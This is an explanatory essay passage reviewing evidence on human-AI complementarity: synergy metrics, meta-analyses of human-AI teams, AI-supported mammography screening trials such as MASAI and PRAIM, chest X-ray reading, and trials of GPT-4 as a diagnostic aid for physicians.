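*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes no assumptions about confidence. It uses records in which a person answers, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Each case is coded with three digits, one for each of these answers, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. So 101 means the person rightly kept her answer when the AI was wrong, and 010 means she wrongly kept it when the AI was right.

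Suppose she never abandons an answer that she and the AI share. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs exactly when

P(101) > P(010) and P(011) > P(100).

The first condition holds when the person is right more often than wrong in overriding the AI, and the second when she is right more often than wrong in giving way to it. If the AI is the more accurate member, the first condition guarantees the second, so counting overrides is enough. With the first AI in the example, the team's score is 85 plus the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones. A radiologist who overrides it 12 times and is right seven times brings the team's score to 87.

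People do sometimes abandon a shared answer. The general result allows for this:

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001) and P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

The right-hand side is the net harm from abandoning answers that the human and the AI shared. For the team to beat its better member, the gains from settling disagreements must exceed that harm. This inequality follows from the definition of synergy, so it holds for any data. It can't forecast anything, whereas Guo and colleagues want to estimate before deployment whether a pair could succeed. But it needs no model of the mind, and a hospital that knows the true diagnoses can use it to find where a team loses accuracy.

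Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven clinical studies in which doctors committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Five used a simulated AI system. The last column shows the number of cases in which doctors kept their own answer when the AI's differed.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Kept rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
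| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

Only the last three show synergy. In the other four, the teams lost to the AI mainly because doctors ignored good advice, which is under-reliance. Across those studies, doctors kept a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when the AI was right, but gave up a right answer in only 14 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong. Having doctors commit to an answer first may have contributed. Campagner and colleagues describe the four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their own counts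 fit under-reliance better.

### What 106 experiments found

The doctors were more accurate than the AI in all three studies with synergy and less accurate in the other four. The same pattern appears in a much larger collection of experiments. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their selection criteria in advance and included only papers that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 effects.

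The experiments used different scales, from accuracy to error to quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean score of the team − mean score of the baseline) / S.

S is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around their mean, pooled across the two groups. Differences tend to come out too large in small samples, and J, a factor slightly below 1, corrects for this. If teams average 70 points, the better member averages 73 and the standard deviation is 13, then g is about −0.23. By convention, values around 0.2 are small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

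The baseline is the better member for synergy and the human alone for augmentation.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Against the better member, when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better member, when creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
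| Against the better member, when the human is better | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Against the better member, when the AI is better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people substantially, but the team still did somewhat worse than its better member. The second result held when Vaccaro and colleagues removed any single effect, experiment or paper, with the average staying between −0.28 and −0.19. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because their checks suggested that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped. They found no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better member.

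Deciding here means choosing from a fixed set of options, and creating means producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference in results between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks alone was not, and it rests on only 34 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine does at least as well, so the human and the AI can divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error is far too wide to support a conclusion.

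Whether a team beat its better member depended most on whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that changed only the task, keeping the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

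Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but part of the difference does not depend on this skill. People are better than the AI at classifying birds, so someone who ignores it already matches the better member, and any good advice she takes is a gain. The AI is 18 points better at judging reviews, so someone who ignores it there would have to start accepting most of its advice just to catch up. People who lean towards their own opinion would therefore produce the same pattern even if they were equally good at judging when to trust the AI in both tasks.

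Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. This was disappointing because much of the field's effort had gone into both.

### How far the average reaches

The synergy results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between experiments or conditions rather than sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular hospital.

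The search also ended in June 2023, so few of the experiments can have used anything like current language models. Newer models are more accurate, which could make the result worse, because the teams that did worst against their better member were those with an AI stronger than the human. But newer models could also improve the result, because they can discuss a case, respond to objections and draft open-ended work, which most of the systems in these experiments could not do.

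Most of the tasks came from the laboratory. About 85 per cent of the effects came from tasks in which participants chose from a fixed list, and many participants were online workers or students with no stake in the outcome. The selection criteria also excluded any task that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, and a partnership might matter most for those tasks. The section on diagnosis and treatment discusses an analysis of 52 clinical studies of doctors using language models.

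Few participants had a chance to learn, either. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined what opportunities to learn the same 74 studies gave participants. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never revealed the correct answers. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

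The conditions with feedback had an average g of +0.12 and those without it −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain when people received feedback (g = +0.30) and a clear loss when they did not (g = −0.31). This might resolve the puzzle about explanations, since they are of little use to people who never find out which ones accompany wrong answers.

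Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effects, and its margin of error includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that mattered. In three studies with case-by-case data, people learned over time to follow a more accurate AI when they had informative signals. That would keep the team from doing worse than the AI alone, but a person who learns to follow the AI every time can only match it.

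The lack of feedback in the older experiments may also make them more realistic for radiology and targeting, where people learn of their errors late or never. If synergy depends on prompt feedback, it should be easier to achieve in work where people get that feedback.

### An experiment that found synergy

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a classroom game in which they ordered stock of a single product, with demand taken from a clothing retailer's sales. Each period, players saw what had sold and which orders had arrived, then decided how much more to order. Unsold stock cost money, and missing stock meant lost sales.

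Each player was due to play three games in random order, one under each of three arrangements. In one, the player received a recommendation from a standard formula used in operations research. In another, the player also saw a recommendation from a language model, with its reasons, and the model had seen the formula's figure. In the third, the model placed the orders, and the player could send it written guidance every four periods. The score is the profit as a share of what a shop would earn by meeting all demand and never holding leftover stock.

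| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, having seen the formula's figure | 0.482 |
| Person, having seen the formula's figure | 0.466 |
| Person, having seen both recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's occasional guidance | 0.464 |

People who saw both recommendations scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the person and the model working alone. The gain disappeared when the person supervised instead of making the final decision.

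Baek and colleagues traced the improvement to particular kinds of correction. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes made the same mistake, and players ordered more than it suggested. In another game, which involved a blazer, players ordered less than the model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand. The players' corrections and the model's suggestions reflected the same sort of common sense, but their errors didn't always occur at the same time, which is the condition the first worked example requires.

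An average can show synergy even if no individual human-AI team does. Suppose the AI scores 50, one player scores 40 alone and another scores 60. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 50 and 60. Their average of 55 beats both the AI's 50 and the unaided players' average of 50, but neither player beats both the AI and her own unaided score.

To rule this out, Baek and colleagues wanted to know how many people scored higher with the AI than both they and the AI would have scored separately. Nobody played the same game both ways, so they derived a lower limit from the two groups' score distributions:

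share who gain ≥ the largest value, over all scores t, of F_a(t) − F_b(t).

F_b(t) is the share of people scoring t or less with the AI, and F_a(t) is the share for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is t or less. If F_a(t) is 70 per cent and F_b(t) is 40 per cent at some score t, at least 30 per cent of people must have gained from collaborating. The estimated minimum shares were 60, 30 and 36 per cent in the three games. With only about 20 people in each group, some gap between F_a and F_b would appear by chance even if nobody had gained, so the 30 and 36 per cent estimates should be treated with caution. The average individual gain was statistically significant in only one game.

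The comparison also favours the team more than it appears to. The "person alone" had the formula's help, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to a person who already uses software. The person and the model were also nearly equal in skill, and the worked example suggests that this favours the team. A stronger model would leave players less to correct. Still, Baek and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the test, in which players made a series of real choices with feedback after each one. The players working with the model beat both baselines, which shows that synergy in decisions is possible with recent models.

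### Whether synergy is the right test

Ferrario and colleagues doubt that teams should aim for synergy. They point out that nobody can observe it when a decision is made, because measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. A team that has shown synergy in the past may also lose it when the software, the patients or the staff change.

The test is also relative. Two poor judges can pass it if they do slightly better together than the better one does alone, and a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse. If the AI is perfect, no team can pass, because loss can't fall below zero. A doctor and a perfect AI would therefore fail the test even if the doctor always followed the AI and every decision was correct.

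Their last objection concerns cost. They define the gain as the better member's loss minus the team's loss, and then subtract the price of obtaining it:

net gain = min(L_human, L_AI) − L_team − λc.

Here c measures the resources the collaboration uses, such as minutes of a doctor's time, and λ is the smallest improvement per minute that the institution considers worthwhile. Take the radiologist who settles 72 per cent of disagreements with the first AI. The team makes 12 errors per 100 scans and the AI alone makes 15, so the team makes 0.03 fewer errors per scan. If the hospital wants at least 0.01 fewer errors for each minute she spends, the net gain is 0.01 when she spends two minutes on each scan. When she spends four, it is −0.01, and her time would do more good elsewhere.

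Ferrario and colleagues would keep synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside validation, user training and error monitoring. They draw on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient could then reasonably accept a diagnosis because the clinic's process has a good record, even though nobody can check at the time whether the team has beaten the software.

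Some of these objections are simpler to address. A hospital can weight errors by their seriousness when it calculates the loss, and can run the test separately for each group of patients. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when the AI makes fewer errors overall. They also accept augmentation as the appropriate measure where law or ethics rules out full automation. But where the AI could lawfully decide alone, a hospital that claims its doctors make the decisions more accurate is claiming synergy, and should be able to show it.

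Making synergy a legal requirement would be a mistake, as Ferrario and colleagues argue, because it would reward hospitals for choosing the worse AI. In the example, a hospital that kept the first AI would meet the requirement with 88 correct answers in 100, while one that bought the better AI would fail it with about 92. The second hospital's failure still matters, because its patients would get 95 correct answers in 100 if the radiologist stopped overruling the software.

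## AI as a second reader of medical scans

Nearly all the mammograms in a screening programme come from healthy women, and European programmes normally have two radiologists read each one. In Germany the two read independently. If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference and either clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 per cent for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of radiologists.

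### How MASAI divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over part of this work at four sites in southwest Sweden. After each woman's images were taken, a computer randomly assigned them to ordinary double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of scans would receive each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

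| Risk score | Radiologists reading | What the software displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | Score |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 and above (extra high) | Two | The same, with a special flag |

The procedure combines three of the arrangements described earlier. The software sorts the scans, gives the radiologist a score before she reads them, and shows her its marks only after she has finished her own reading. Hiding the marks until then is a sensible precaution. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced mammogram readers.

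Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score early so that they would know how common cancer was among the scans in front of them. They wanted radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. They also told radiologists to recall every woman with an extra-high score unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists often used that exception, recalling only 38.9 per cent of these women.

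Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. This should have spread skill and tiredness fairly evenly between the groups. But the radiologists knew which group they were reading, which is unavoidable when one group's scans come with a score.

### Cancers found, and cancers missed

The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The last three rows of the table come from the follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

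| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

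Radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers (95% confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent) than those without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of healthy women called back for tests. This is augmentation as defined here, and the baseline was demanding because most scans in the AI group had one reader while those in the other group had two. The trial can't show synergy because it had no group whose scans were read by the software alone. It also tested the sorting, scores and marks together, so it can't show which of them helped most.

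The increase in detection was only about 20 per cent in the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software better as the trial went on. That would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that teams did better when people received feedback, since screening radiologists learn what happened to the women they recalled. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance.

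Finding more cancers is only good if it helps the women screened. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis, and treating it puts a woman through unnecessary surgery. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. None of the extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed. These results are encouraging, but a count of detected cancers can't show how many would have caused harm, or how many cancers both groups of readers missed.

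That is why the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last screening). Doctors usually find these cancers because of a lump or other symptom. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew quickly afterwards. If AI-supported reading catches dangerous cancers that double reading would have missed, there should be fewer interval cancers.

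The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a moderate increase. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the data ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more. The data narrowly met this standard. The MASAI trial therefore gives good evidence that a screening service can cut its readings by nearly half without many more interval cancers, but it does not prove that AI reduces them.

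A larger fall in interval cancers was perhaps never likely. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers, and could see signs of cancer in only 31 per cent. If the proportion is similar in Sweden, a reader who caught every visible cancer would still miss more than two-thirds of interval cancers.

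The rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, needs careful interpretation for a related reason. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so sensitivity was 338/420 against 262/355. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that similar cancers in the other group were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Some will turn up at the next screening, when they may be harder to treat, and some might never have turned up. Results from later screening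 rounds could help show how many cancers are of each kind.

Gommers and colleagues report fewer of the more worrying interval cancers in the AI group, with 75 invasive cancers against 89, and 38 cancers larger than 2 cm against 48. They present these comparisons as descriptive, not as statistical tests. The trial also used only one brand each of software and mammography machine, in a region that recalls few women by international standards.

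### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM, a German study, was over four times as large and much closer to ordinary practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each of the 119 radiologists could choose, scan by scan, between a viewer with AI and the usual one without it. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the AI viewer. In more than half of those cases, only one did.

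The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious 56.7 per cent of scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It did not flag the most suspicious 1.5 per cent at first. If the radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this alert a safety net.

The safety net covered 3,959 scans in the AI group, many of which radiologists had already flagged. It showed an alert on 2,233, and readers changed their minds on 1,077 of those, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts are unusually direct evidence of software correcting a person, because the radiologist had already committed to an answer and was about to clear the scan. The second reader might still have caught some of these cancers.

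After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a great deal. Partway through the study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. Switching moved suspicious scans, and with them cancers, into the control group. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gap of only about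 8 per cent.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use the AI viewer for a scan with a given tag. They then gave most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it. They also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8 per cent, close to the zero expected if the method works. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so this test could have missed a moderate bias. This kind of correction is also less reliable than random assignment. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

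PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up. Still, both studies found more cancers without a clear rise in recalls, even though they used different software and procedures and had different weaknesses. This makes it much less likely that either result is a fluke.

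### Why chest X-rays came out differently

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, that radiologists do not always make similar gains when they use accurate software. They paid 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

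The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' answers did move towards the AI's predictions. This improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The AI's help also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident.

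Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a comparison to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let s_H be what the radiologist has learned from the case and s_A the AI's prediction. The correct calculation is

odds(disease | s_H, s_A) = odds(disease | s_H) × P(s_A | disease, s_H) / P(s_A | no disease, s_H).

The fraction at the end measures how much the AI's prediction adds to what she already knows. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also wrongly treat the prediction as independent of what they saw, although both come largely from the same image.

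Suppose, using invented figures, that a faint shadow leads a radiologist to estimate a 20 per cent chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. She considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, so she should diagnose disease if the odds exceed one-third. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. But the prediction is based on the same shadow, and among patients with such a shadow it is only 1.2 times as common in the sick. The correct odds are therefore 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, and she should still not diagnose disease. If she instead treats the prediction as independent but gives it half its weight, she multiplies her odds by 2, the square root of 4, and gets 0.5, so she diagnoses disease when she would rightly have decided against it without the AI.

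Automation neglect alone would not cause this harm. A radiologist who merely under-weights the AI ends up between her original belief and the correct one, so any change in her decision is an improvement. If she also counts the same evidence twice, she can overshoot the correct belief.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. They assigned most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only a few to the radiologist with the AI's help. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's information with their own, many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist.

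This evidence also has limits. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. The AI was built on a method from 2019. A newer one would presumably be more accurate, but radiologists would still need to learn how to combine its predictions with what they have seen themselves.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people gave too little weight to AI advice, as Agarwal and colleagues had found with radiologists. (A DGP is a data-generating process, the mechanism behind the data.) People who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, so telling radiologists how well the software performs might correct part of the error. It might not stop them from counting the same shadow twice, once in their own reading of the scan and once in the software's.

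The contrast with MASAI is smaller than it looks. Much of MASAI's reduction in reading work came from the software deciding how many people would read a scan, which doesn't depend on anyone weighing its advice well. Mammogram readers were also answering one main question, whether to recall the woman, and had more than one chance to notice a cancer. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to consider many diseases, often using a clinical history that the AI hasn't seen. Hospitals should therefore be wary of citing breast screening as evidence for software that displays probabilities to a radiologist in general practice.

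Radiologists' habits also change as they use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in clinical use. Disagreements between radiologists and the software fell sharply and then levelled off. This could mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they began checking it less carefully. Follow-up scans tended to support radiologists more often when they diagnosed a clot the software had missed than when they dismissed one it had flagged. In this setting, people seem to add more by catching the software's misses than by rejecting its alarms.

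### What 140 studies measured

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned the interpretation of diagnostic tests, mostly with a clear reference answer, and the evidence of benefit is most consistent for this task.

| Type of work | Studies | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative |
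|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interpretation | 88 | 75 | 11 | 2 |
| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Administration and documentation | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Overall, 121 of the 140 studies reported positive results, where "positive" means better than people working without AI on whatever outcome the researchers chose. In some studies, that outcome was whether staff liked the system. These results therefore need not conflict with the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when they compared teams with their better member. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 could not have shown whether a team did worse than its software.

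Benefits were clearest when the software did a limited job, such as highlighting part of an image or putting urgent cases first, and a clinician made the final decision. Frequent false alarms and awkward interfaces added work.

Few studies followed patients long enough to learn whether they benefited. Even among the 26 studies on treatment, only four measured patient outcomes, such as the number of asthma attacks. Finding a fracture sooner does not help the patient if the wait for surgery is just as long. MASAI is unusual in following women for two years, but even interval cancers are a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, the outcome that matters most to the women. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the best evidence for AI that flags findings, because both have randomised trials. Colonoscopy also raises questions about doctors' skill,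 which a later section covers.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A screening service might stop having anyone read mammograms that software identifies as almost certainly normal. Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to estimate the effect of automatically clearing every scan tagged normal. Radiologists would have 56.7 per cent fewer scans to read. Cancer detection would still be 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, and recalls 15 per cent lower.

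In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women with these scans, and 20 of them had cancer. Automatically clearing these scans would have spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall but missed 20 cancers. Many health services might accept that trade-off, particularly if radiologists used the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere.

The figure of 20 may be too low, however. In the control group, radiologists reading without the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software would have tagged normal. That is about one in 4,300, against one in 7,700 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the gap. But the tag could also have made them look less carefully, since they spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 on the others. If so, readers in the AI group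 missed some cancers that a reader who had not seen the tag would have caught.

Other evidence suggests that the software reads about as well as people do. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed on a par with two radiologists. Even when AI read alone, radiologists in a consensus conference still examined what it had flagged. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, describes a review in which AI clearly beat radiologists in test sessions but only matched their past readings of ordinary screening scans. Test sessions probably understate how well radiologists do in practice.

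In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, went further and suggested that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This follows from the chest X-ray results, where assistance did harm in the other situations. It is also a form of rejection learning and shares that method's weakness, which is that the AI's confidence alone does not show whether the clinician would do better.

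In MASAI a radiologist read every scan, including those with the lowest scores, so its reassuring interval-cancer result does not cover machine-only reading. Regulation has also been built around human involvement. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration typically support clinicians rather than act autonomously. The EU's AI Act, as Strong and colleagues describe it, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them and intervene. It is a separate question whether such a rule requires a radiologist to look at each scan or allows one to supervise the service as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace human double reading, after an assessment of the risks and the legal position.

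ScienceBlog reports that some programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. If radiologists stop reading the scans that AI tags as normal, a service loses its quickest way of finding the software's mistakes, unless it keeps sending them a random sample of those scans with the tag removed.

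## Language models in diagnosis and treatment

Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, who starts with a fixed question, a doctor seeing a new patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which of many diseases could explain the answers. Language models can attempt much of this work because they accept notes in ordinary prose and return possible diagnoses with reasons.

### Two trials on the same six cases

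In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The other half had only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

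For each case, the physicians listed three candidate diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92 per cent.

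Goh and colleagues suggested that the wording of the prompts might explain why the physicians gained little from a model that did well by itself. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs however they chose. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two other proposed reasons, that physicians stuck to their first ideas and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

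The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points available for each case, 15 were for the three candidate diagnoses and the evidence about them, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A physician who recognised the disease at once but wrote little about the alternatives would lose points that a model gains by writing a full answer. The gap between 92 and 74 per cent therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 named the right disease that much more often.

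In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the prompting problem by writing standing instructions for GPT-4 and having 70 physicians paste in each case whole. The model gave its own assessment and could then compare it with the physician's, setting out where the two disagreed and criticising both. One group of 27 physicians consulted the model from the start, while the other 43 first answered with ordinary resources, then pasted in their answers and revised them. The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial.

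| Trial | Usual resources | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

This time the physicians clearly did better with the model than without it. But neither group beat the model alone, so the trial shows augmentation but no sign of synergy. The differences between the teams and the model were small enough to be due to chance. The model's score, which the abstract gives as 90 per cent (the median was 89.5), is based on only 30 answers. It may also be slightly too low, because the model suggested seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three.

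The 75 per cent baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second, so their 7-point gain includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. The new instructions probably helped, but the physicians in the second trial were also more used to language models. About 39 per cent used one at least weekly, against 16 per cent in the first trial.

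Everett and colleagues also found that when physicians answered first, their answers seemed to influence the model's. The model had been told to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of second-opinion cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not been given the physician's answer. A second opinion that copies the first makes the model more likely to share the physician's errors, and is least useful when the physician is wrong. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case before giving it the physician's answer.

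### Faster, but not always more accurate

In 2026, the ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, software already certified as a diagnostic support system. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries. One group could consult Prof. Valmed, and the other used conventional search tools. Both groups answered before and after consulting their tools.

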